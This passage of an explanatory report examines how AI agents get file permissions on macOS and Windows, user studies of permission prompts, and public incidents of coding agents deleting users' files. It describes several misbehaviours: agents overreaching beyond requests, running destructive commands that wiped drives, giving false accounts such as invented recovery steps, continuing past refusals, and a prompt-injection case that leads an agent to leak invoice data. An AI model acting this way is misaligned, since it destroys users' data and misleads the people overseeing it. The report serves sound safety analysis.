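According to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, the blunt warning begins "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from", followed by the app's name. The user has to accept abilities that include "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data" and "View Hidden and Recently Deleted Photos". Someone who has never used a terminal can understand these phrases.

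Apple also divided a second broad permission. In macOS 27.2, one setting lets an app read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. macOS 27.3 replaces it with two settings, one for assistive technology and one for automation, called "System & App Protection Override". With the automation setting, a user could let an agent operate Mail but not Messages, and require it to ask every time. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another.

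This could matter for Cowork, whose own file checks no longer apply once Claude is working on the screen. A limit set in macOS would still apply, provided that the new setting covers the way Claude controls the screen.

Apple released the third beta of macOS 27.3 about two weeks after the second, according to appgefahren's *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 ist da*, and the press expected the public release in December. Until users install the update, they can still grant access to mail, messages and browsing history only as a group.

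### What the new screens leave to the user

Users can still grant full access despite the warning. Before the new version appeared, Tsai argued that a scarier message might mostly shift the blame to the user. People install Muse because they want it to do more than Siri, Apple's own assistant, and they probably want it to find things in their mail or messages. At that time, the only way Apple let them do that was to share everything, and a stronger warning would only have discouraged them from doing so.

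Letting users choose folders answers much of that objection. A user could in principle let an agent search their mail without giving it their browsing history. But an app still can't tell macOS which folders it needs or detect which ones the user has chosen. Apple advises users who aren't sure to contact the app's developer. Someone who wants an agent to find a landlord's email may not know where the Mac stores mail, and if they choose the wrong folder, the agent won't find the email. Full access takes more clicks but is more likely to work, so users could be tempted to grant it after a failed attempt.

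Tsai also wants a read-only option. An agent that only has to find a receipt doesn't need permission to change or delete it, but users can't grant read access alone. IBTimes Australia notes that the controls don't stop prompt injection either.

The new screens also do not affect permissions that users have already granted. People who turned on Full Disk Access for an agent before the change keep the old setting unless they go back and review it, though they may need the explanation most.

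Users can also disable the new warnings with Terminal commands, though they then lose some of the new controls, according to *macOS 27.3*, a report on the German site ifun. This is convenient for experts, but many agents can run shell commands, so Apple has to make sure that an agent can't turn the warnings off itself.

It is too early to know whether the screens change what people decide. Only testers had them in November, and people who install developer test versions of an operating system are unlikely to resemble the newcomers Apple wants to protect. An earlier attempt gives some reason for doubt. In 2024, macOS Sequoia began asking users every week, and after every restart, to reconfirm apps that record the screen. TidBITS's *macOS 15 Sequoia’s Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security* (2024) argued that the repetition made people less alert to security. The new Full Disk Access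 screens avoid this by putting the effort into one decision. The "ask every time" setting for automation could bring the problem back, but only if the user chooses it.

### Objections from developers, and Apple's own interest

Mac developers have objected to tighter controls for years. Gruber (2024), in *The Mac Is a Power Tool*, accepted that most apps should run in a sandbox, but still wanted to be able to give trusted apps access to the whole filesystem. He found it infuriating to keep confirming permissions he had already granted. When Apple announced the changes in October 2026, he worried that the company would restrict Full Disk Access too much. After the details appeared, he said the changes gave users more control over their Macs.

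Other developers have practical complaints. Tsai uses Full Disk Access in nearly all his apps, often to work around a missing or broken macOS function. His spam filter needs access to the user's mail but not to their messages or browsing history, so he would welcome a narrower permission that worked well. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubts that apps will handle every combination of allowed and refused items, or that users will understand what each combination means.

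macOS doesn't make it easy for an app to help. Some developers used to check whether they had Full Disk Access by trying to open the permission database. Since Apple moved it, that check fails even when the user has granted access, as a developer reports on Apple's forum in *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*. An agent app that can't reliably determine its own permissions can't reliably tell its user about them.

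The permission system also has faults that a newcomer would struggle to fix. Tsai still gets support requests from people whose settings don't take effect. Sometimes a Terminal command helps, and in the worst cases the user has to reinstall macOS.

A deeper objection is that Apple makes an agent too, and the case for operating-system control starts from the agent maker's interest in broad access. Heer points out that Siri and Apple Intelligence can access the data in apps unless the user excludes an app, whereas outside agents have to ask. He doesn't think Apple is making the change to protect Siri, but he worries that companies in its position can use privacy arguments to hold back competitors. According to appgefahren, macOS 27.3, which adds the warnings, will also let Siri manage files and folders.

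The warnings have a real basis despite the conflict of interest, because an agent with Full Disk Access can delete the user's photos. But the conflict means users get a detailed explanation of the risks for one company's agent and possibly none for another's. Siri could also misinterpret a request to tidy a folder.

Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that developers of backup and assistive software can apply to keep the old, simpler approval for new installations, and that known apps of this kind keep it for now without applying. This exemption is sensible for backups, but it also lets Apple decide which products users can set up without the warnings.

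### Separate accounts for agents on Windows

On a Mac, macOS attaches file permissions to the app. Microsoft is working on a design for Windows 11 that instead gives an agent its own standard user account, separate from the user's. As Shivam described the plan in October 2026, the agent starts with limited permissions, and the user can explicitly grant it access to more resources. The agent also gets its own workspace, which limits what it can see of the user's desktop activity.

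The advantage of operating-system control is clearest for shell commands, which normally run with the user's own rights. If the agent ran them under a separate account, Windows could block the deletion of any file that account has no right to. The user would then choose which folders to give the agent access to, instead of working out what to remove from an app that starts with access to nearly everything.

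Microsoft plans to apply the same idea to some of the connectors that link agents to other programs. These connectors would run under a separate agent account and could not access the user's files, settings, passwords or open applications unless the user allowed it.

Shivam describes these controls as part of a framework still in development. Some newer Windows computers already have a settings page called AI Components, which lists only the models built into Windows features, such as image generation in Paint, and lets the user uninstall them. It doesn't show models that the user runs through OpenClaw, and it isn't a permission list, though it is easy to mistake for one.

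Separate accounts would still leave the user to decide what access to give the agent. Someone who wants help with Documents has to give the agent access to that folder, and Windows can't determine from the folder's name whether the agent should delete an old letter in it. The design also protects people only if their apps run agents in these accounts, because an agent that runs as an ordinary program still has the user's own rights.

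## Can people without technical training judge permission requests?

All four protections leave some decisions to the user. A reviewing model can pass doubtful actions to the user, YoloFS waits for the user to commit the changes, and Apple's new warning still lets the user grant full access. The protections therefore depend, to different degrees, on how well people decide. Supporters of user approval expect users to refuse what they don't want, while supporters of the other three protections expect users to miss much of it.

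A prompt or warning protects people only if they refuse harmful requests. Refusing every request would stop all the harmful ones but make the agent useless, so a fair test has to count both the harmful requests people approve and the useful ones they refuse. In August 2026, Yan ran such a test with people who don't work in software.

### A simulated day with seven actions nobody requested

Yan's results cover 113 adults in the United States, each paid $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. In a simulation with no real accounts or money, they supervised a scripted assistant through one day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing their travel plans. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

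Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they allowed or denied each of the 18 actions themselves. The second used a form of auto-review: a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged each action before the study began. It let eight necessary actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

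| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Auto-review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach, stopping 97 of 245 cases. After statistical adjustment, that was 20.1 percentage points less than asking participants to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than auto-review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but took about half a minute to set, and the total time saved was too small to be statistically reliable. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every design, so participants weren't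 simply refusing everything.

The model in the auto-review design identified every case of overreach, which is better than real reviewers manage. But it couldn't refuse anything itself, and 46 percent of those cases ran because participants approved them. Yan's experiment didn't test a design like Claude Code's classifier, which blocks a suspicious action and usually leaves the agent to find another way. Still, the result weakens the argument for correcting a reviewer's mistakes about consent by sending every doubtful case to the user.

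### Why "ask" gave so little protection

The standing rules could have stopped all the overreach without any prompts, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. They chose "never" 16 times and "allow" ten times. "Never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach, and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 cases triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them (66.8 percent).

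"Ask" was often a reasonable choice because the categories were too broad for one answer to suit every case. For spending, someone who chose "never" would have lost the ride to the airport, and someone who chose "allow" would have bought the lounge pass. But that doesn't fully explain the result. For private information, 23 of 35 people still chose "ask", even though "never" wouldn't have blocked any necessary action. They couldn't have known that when they chose, because they didn't know which actions would come up.

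It is harder to explain why people who had asked for prompts then approved more of them than people in the other two groups. They don't seem to have rushed, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the group prompted for every action, although that group also had more easy decisions. Choosing "ask" may have felt like a precaution in itself, which made the later prompt seem less important. Yan's experiment can't confirm this because the designs differed in several ways.

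Part of the difference comes from who received the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information were presumably the most protective, but they received no prompts for those actions, so the 66.8 percent excludes them. Of the 23 people who were prompted about reading private messages, 17 approved, or 74 percent. Adding the two people whose rules allowed it automatically, the assistant read the messages of 19 of all 35 participants, or 54 percent. When people had to approve or deny every action, it read the messages of 12 of 34, or 35 percent. Counting all participants therefore shrinks the gap by about half, from 39 to 19 percentage points.

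Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, and the ratings didn't differ reliably between them. An app maker that judged its permission system by customer satisfaction could therefore miss the problem.

### Were the approvals really mistakes?

Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. The approval rates for the seven actions suggest people welcomed at least one of them. The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask".

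| Unrequested action | Approve every action | Auto-review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
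| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Most people would probably be glad of an assistant that checked their flight. Excluding the call to the airport lowers the approval rates but doesn't change their order. Participants who decided on every action still approved 32 percent of unrequested actions, compared with 40 percent with auto-review and 61 percent under standing rules.

Some people may have wanted the travel insurance too. But before the simulated day began, Yan had also asked participants whether an assistant should do such things automatically, ask first or never do them. In 56 cases, a participant with standing rules was prompted to approve an overreach action after answering "never" for a similar example. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

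The wording may have contributed. The earlier question was about an assistant permanently erasing an old record "you didn't ask it to touch". The prompt during the day said only "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". Both are in plain language, but the second doesn't mention that nobody requested the deletion. A participant who was busy supervising a trip had to notice that on their own.

The timesheet is the closest of the seven to a desktop tidying job, and about a third of people let the assistant delete it even when they had to approve every action. This weakens the argument that users can protect their files as long as prompts avoid technical language. People who can't read a shell command need a plain description, but the description alone evidently isn't enough to protect their files.

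The simulation could have made these rates higher or lower than they would be in real life. Approving an imaginary purchase costs nothing, and people might guard their own bank records more closely than a fictional traveler's. On the other hand, Yan told participants that their job was to supervise the assistant, and they had nothing else to do, whereas people who give an agent a chore usually want to think about something else.

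Recruitment was also uneven. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for standing rules because that group was small. Among participants from the random phase alone, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action, so the later recruits didn't create the effect. But only 16 people in that phase had standing rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. If all three designs were equally likely, chance alone would rarely produce so small a group. More people may have abandoned the session when they had to set rules, in which case those who finished could differ from the rest.

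### Telling people what an action would complete

A permission prompt could flag some problems that the user would otherwise miss. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with an agent whose individual actions looked harmless. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name is unremarkable, so the request doesn't reveal that the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

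The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each one 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. Twenty people used each of four permission prompts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones to explain what the action would do, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't state that this broke the user's instructions.

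| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who received more of the relevant facts approved far fewer harmful requests. The evidence that the consequence statement itself helped is weaker. Compared with the log, it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each prompt.

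The approach also needs software that can correctly determine the consequence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent derived from which others. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and had too little evidence to classify six. Users would get no warning of a missed violation, and they might trust a confident but wrong statement more than no statement.

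When the researchers let the monitor block actions itself, one agent completed unauthorized actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52. People with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The two tests used different cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that automatic enforcement is the better option when a user has stated a clear limit, such as "summary totals only." A request like "tidy my desktop" sets no clear limit, so a monitor would have nothing to compare a deletion with.

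A longer prompt also takes more time, and its value depends on how often requests are harmful. Suppose one request in 100 were harmful, instead of the experiment's one in two, and people otherwise behaved the same way. Over 100 requests, people shown the consequence statement would stop about 0.3 more harmful actions than people shown the short description, but would wrongly refuse about six more harmless ones. They would also spend 55 minutes deciding instead of 27. Few people would put up with this for every file an agent moves, so detailed prompts make the most sense for the few actions that are both doubtful and hard to undo.

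### What happens after the first hundred prompts

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions and Hossain's 12, apart from practice, so neither experiment can show what happens to people who answer prompts every day.

Evidence that people may judge permission requests poorly predates AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell as evidence that people accept consent dialogs without much thought if they resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. Later work found that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Warnings can still be useful, and a large 2013 study of web browsers by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that their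 effect depends strongly on how they are designed.

Some people who work with agents professionally also say they pay little attention to permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of the 107 said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, a third said they skimmed requests, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

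The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. They also reported their own behavior, and people don't readily admit to carelessness. The researchers think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third. A higher share would fit with the finding that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of prompts, although many of those prompts were surely harmless.

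The practitioners still paid attention to some requests. Three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. Such selective attention may be the best anyone can manage, but it depends on recognizing which requests are risky. Unlike a programmer, a newcomer has to rely on the app to point out that "sudo" runs a command with administrator rights.

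Technical knowledge may protect people less than expected. Nearly half of the interviewees said they understood what their agents did only partly or not at all. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), domain professionals did worse than general users, and only 24 percent of users noticed an initial security disclaimer.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had proposed for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined during the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

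Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best fits this pattern, but they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, approving more of it with fewer comments would be sensible. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt, and most home users have never done it.

### Do experienced users supervise in a better way?

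A more hopeful interpretation is that people learn to supervise agents without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

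The interruptions don't show that users were catching dangerous actions. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for them. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The second, at 17 percent, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Of these reasons, only doing too much sounds like overreach, and Anthropic doesn't report it separately.

The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have switched off the prompts early regardless of what they learned. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and some of the change is probably due to people discovering that they could turn it off.

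Even if programmers learn to supervise this way, home users may not be able to. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to check because people can test and compare it before releasing it. Nobody can run a test to find out whether a folder of family documents is missing something. A user who notices the agent deleting the wrong photos can interrupt it, but some photos will already be gone.

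### Better prompts, and the trial nobody has run

The best-supported improvement is for a prompt to repeat the user's request and show how the action relates to it. For the tidying job, it could show that the user asked for a tidier desktop and didn't mention deleting anything, but the agent is trying to delete notes.txt permanently. The harness or a separate monitor would have to write this text, since the agent that made the mistake is a poor judge of it. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this information helps, though nobody has tested it on ordinary files.

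The case for few prompts is also fairly strong. It rests on the older research, the practitioners' accounts and the time a careful decision takes. Moving a file within a connected folder hardly justifies a prompt if the app can undo the move.

Other proposals are plausible but untested. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user could cancel a reversible action, and a preview of the prompts that an "ask" rule would produce. Yan also suggests that an app could turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, if the user confirms it. The confirmation matters because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. This is also a problem for systems like the one Wu and colleagues tested, which use a person's earlier answers to predict what they would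 allow.

Permission prompts should also make clearer what a refusal covers. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued with the task. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a photo probably doesn't want the agent to overwrite it either, so the prompt could offer to block both.

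Nobody seems to have published a field experiment on whether people without technical training can judge permission requests while they use an agent on their own files. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes sessions with a real agent, OpenClaw, but the participants were 20 computer science students who each spent about 45 minutes with it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could run a much larger trial, since they already control the permission prompts and record users' answers.

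Such a trial would assign new users at random to different prompts and follow them for at least several weeks. To measure whether users still notice overreach, the researchers could plant requests that overreach. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar check, inserting known errors into an agent's work to see whether users catch them. On a desktop, the agent might ask to delete a file that matters to the user, while the app secretly keeps a copy and cancels the deletion. Participants would have to agree to these tests in advance without knowing when they would come. The planted requests would also have to be rare, because people who expect half of all requests to be harmful will read them differently.

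With one planted request per person, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough for the trial to tell a 40 percent approval rate from a 60 percent one. Measuring how attention changes over time would take more people or more planted requests. The researchers would also need to count the useful actions that people refused and how many people turned the prompts off. One group could receive no prompts during the task and review a list of changed files at the end, which would show whether people judge results better than they judge requests.

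## How does broad file access lead to lost or damaged files?

Until somebody runs such a trial, the main evidence on how agents treat people's own files is public accounts from users who lost some. A loss can have several causes at once: the agent chooses a wrong action, the harness lets it run, and the user's permissions let the agent reach files unrelated to the job. If most losses extend beyond the folder the agent needed, limiting its access to that folder would prevent them. If agents mostly ruin files that the job required them to handle, limiting access changes little, and people need a way to restore earlier versions.

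### Who reported the 290 cases

Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem by collecting 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action and tried to count each event only once, though two entries seem to describe the same erased drive.

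The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, in which an agent did actual harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The other 83 are weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand to settle their categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. They call the harm in the 158 incidents confirmed, but they worked from public posts, and much of the evidence is users' own descriptions of what happened.

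The collection can't show how often agents destroy files, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. One loss per thousand users and one per hundred thousand could both produce 158 incidents, depending on how many affected people post about it. People who quickly restored a file have little reason to write about it, so the reported losses are probably worse than average. The collection also leaves out people who never noticed that a file was missing.

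Five coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and Copilot) account for 255 of the reports. Only two reports, both filed under Claude Code, are about Cowork. Most of the people reporting were therefore probably programmers, who often have version control to help them recover files. A home user might find the same accident harder to reverse.

### Where the damage happened

Zhong and colleagues recorded what the agent did in each of the 207 incidents and exploits, where it did it and whether the user could recover, leaving out cases where the answer was unknown. The harm extended outside the project folder in 42 percent of cases, affecting system files in 15 percent, the user's other files in 14 percent and secrets such as passwords in 13 percent. In the other 58 percent, the harm stayed inside the project folder, so even a perfectly enforced folder limit would not have prevented it.

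That share would probably be larger for home users. A programmer's project folder usually holds one piece of work, while someone who connects their Desktop or Documents folder gives the agent access to a large part of their files.

Agents overwrote files or otherwise changed their contents in 44 percent of the cases of harm, deleted files in 39 percent and leaked secrets in 17 percent. Some replaced real text with a placeholder or emptied a file without deleting it. One person asked Codex to read a folder and found that it had overwritten a research document with summaries, and the undo feature didn't work. A confirmation prompt that appears only before deletions, like Cowork's, would not appear before an overwrite like this.

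Data was permanently lost in 40 percent of cases, with total loss in 23 percent and partial loss in 17 percent. Another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to reverse. Among cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent, for example by inventing recovery steps.

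### Most reports have more than one cause

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports. A report can count toward several rows.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** |
| Chose a wrong action | 130 |
| Didn't follow an instruction | 56 |
| Followed an attacker's instruction | 21 |
| **Harness** | **218** |
| A guardrail failed | 147 |
| Fixed rules didn't suit the task | 130 |
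| **User review** | **105** |
| Actions ran under auto-approval | 80 |
| The prompt didn't reveal what would happen | 31 |

The three main totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 per report. A typical loss might start with a model's mistake that a filter misses and the user has chosen not to review.

The totals alone don't show whether the harness or the model failed more often when files were at risk. Harnesses contributed to three-quarters of the reports, but the reports include 83 weaknesses, many of which are complaints about the harness itself, such as Codex asking again after a user had told it not to. If all 83 counted against the harness, it would have contributed to 135 of the 207 cases with actual harm or a demonstrated attack. The model could have contributed to as many as 168 of those cases.

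Auto-approval appears in 80 reports, or 28 percent. The true share may be higher because people don't always mention their settings, but user carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the reports.

In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, in 50 it went further than the user had asked, and in 27 it knew what to do but used a tool incorrectly. One person asked Claude Code to reorganize a folder of teaching materials. It was supposed to archive the files it couldn't categorize, but it deleted them, destroying years of work. In another case, an agent tried to delete a folder named "~" and deleted the user's entire home folder, because "~" is also the standard abbreviation for it. Restricting the agent to the project folder would have prevented the second accident but not the first, where the agent deleted files in the folder it had been asked to work on.

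### Two desktops that needed tidying

In February 2026, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, he gave it permission to delete "temporary office files". Cowork deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photos that his wife had taken over 15 years. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes Claude's message admitting the mistake. Claude's script had run "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, on a folder that Claude had mistaken for a separate, empty one.

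The photos weren't in the Trash. Time Machine and ordinary disk recovery also failed, although NDTV doesn't explain why. Apple's support staff then told Davidov about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used it to get the photos back.

This account comes from Davidov's posts and screenshot, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the deletion as alleged. If the account is accurate, the folder access wasn't excessive, because tidying a desktop requires access to it, and Claude wrote that it was reorganizing the photos when it made the mistake.

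Davidov had temporary files in mind when he gave permission to delete, but nothing seems to have limited the deletions to those. When Michael and Roesner tested Cowork a few months later, its prompt asked for permission to delete files throughout the folder. If the February version did the same, Davidov may have permitted far more than he meant to. Claude also chose an unnecessarily dangerous command. On a Mac, "rmdir" removes only empty folders, so it would have left the photos in place and exposed the error.

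Davidov warned others not to let Cowork touch anything that is hard to repair. Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop* invites people to give Cowork access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away". Few family desktops hold only files that are easy to repair, so accepting that invitation would usually mean going against Davidov's warning.

In *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D* (2026), a Cursor user reported that around June 2, 2026, they asked the agent to clean up a desktop they had moved to a second hard drive on a Windows 11 computer. The agent deleted more than 30 years of personal files and left only a few folders of programming work. Recovery software found files of plausible sizes, but none would open, and a sample photo contained only zeros. Windows had kept no previous versions of the files.

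The user didn't describe any prompts or identify the command that ran, so the cause is unverified. The agent may have sorted the desktop deliberately and treated everything except code as clutter, since a mistyped path would be unlikely to spare the programming folders in particular. But a deletion that stopped partway could also have left those folders behind.

A reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff advised the user to turn off auto-run, keep backups and not let the agent work in folders with personal files outside a project. This is reasonable advice for a code editor, but following it would have prevented the agent from doing the job the user requested.

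Zhong and colleagues' collection contains only one case of harm by Cowork, and it would have been harder to notice in time. iCloud can move a file's contents off the Mac and leave an empty placeholder on the disk. Cowork copied the placeholders for 110 sensitive legal documents, which produced only zero-byte files, and then deleted the originals.

### How a request about one folder reached a whole drive

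Broad file access matters much more when the agent gets the location wrong. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a photographer in Greece, not a developer, who was using Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to build a program that would sort his pictures by rating. Late in 2025, he asked the agent to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files, and it wiped his entire drive. He received no prompt because he had switched on Turbo mode, which runs commands without user input.

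Google's Antigravity agent ran "rmdir /s /q d:\", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. On Windows, that command deletes everything on the D drive without asking for confirmation. Zhong and colleagues say the agent targeted the wrong location because it mishandled the quotation marks around the path. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that recovery software couldn't restore the developer's media files, but he had already backed up most of the lost files to another drive. Google said it was investigating.

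Tassos accepted some responsibility for trusting the tool but also blamed its design for lacking a guardrail against an obviously dangerous command. In another of the 290 reports, a Cursor agent also mishandled quotation marks and erased more than 350 GB from a D drive, even though the user had turned on two guardrails, File-Deletion Protection and External-File Protection.

Some people grant broad access without realizing it. In March 2026, soon after the Codex app reached Windows, a user wrote in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that they had added one project folder and turned on Full Access, which they naturally took to mean full access to that folder. Codex deleted more than 370 GB, including almost all of their own files, installed programs, and games.

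A second user in the thread lost 700 GB across the main drive after asking Codex to delete the unnecessary files in a project. A third lost about 240 GB after asking it to move some source code to a drive with more space. OpenAI says that in the narrower Auto setting, Codex works on its own inside the project folder but asks before editing files elsewhere.

OpenAI later investigated a handful of unexpected deletions by a newer model, GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), they happened when users had enabled full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or auto-review. The model tried to change $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

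This is the clearest explanation that any company has given for such losses. OpenAI has an interest in stressing the settings its customers chose, but Sottiaux also acknowledged the model's error, and the two explanations are compatible. The error destroyed a home folder because the model had full access. A working sandbox around the project would probably have blocked the deletion and produced an error message.

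When an agent has broad file access, one stray item in a command can delete files the user meant to keep. Willison (2025) recorded a case from December 2025 in which Claude Code deleted most of a Mac user's files with a command that listed three project folders and then "~/", the user's home folder. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, points out that modern solid-state drives soon clear the space deleted files occupied, so recovery software can't restore them.

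### About ten prompts during a game of chess

In the cases so far, the user either received no prompt or didn't mention one. *Bug? that deleted all my files from macbook* describes a case with almost ten. A Cursor user was playing chess in the browser while an agent made changes to a mobile app. A series of pop-ups appeared, apparently from macOS, with requests for Cursor to access something related to FaceTime, then the Downloads folder, then Documents and so on. The user mostly clicked "allow", assuming that the requests were related to a Cursor update installed a few hours earlier.

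After the game, the folders on the desktop were gone, along with the downloads, the documents and most of the app project. Apple's support staff searched the Mac by screen sharing and found nothing. The user had no Time Machine or cloud backup.

It isn't certain that the agent did this. The user couldn't remember the last request, and someone replying on Cursor's forum said the exact cause was hard to determine, but that the agent might already have been deleting Downloads and Documents when the prompts appeared. If a command were going through the home folder, macOS would stop it at each protected location and ask the user for permission, which would look much like what this user saw.

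The cause is even less clear in other reports. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a user lost the contents of a folder twice, without any prompt, and wondered whether macOS had caused the loss.

If the agent was responsible in the chess case, the macOS permission prompts gave the user a chance to limit the damage, because each refusal would have protected a folder. But the prompts covered only access to a location, and macOS had no way to tell the user that the agent would use that access to delete files. The user might have asked why a mobile app project needed anything from FaceTime, but was thinking about chess and already had an innocent explanation in mind.

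Zhong and colleagues' collection contains similar approvals. One user repeatedly let Claude delete configuration files without reading the prompts. Another clicked "allow always" while Gemini was installing some software, and Gemini then deleted the contents of their Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders. In another case, a permission prompt stopped Copilot from deleting an entire folder after the user asked it to move a file. People rarely have a reason to post about successes like that, so the collection must underrepresent them.

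### An instruction that didn't hold

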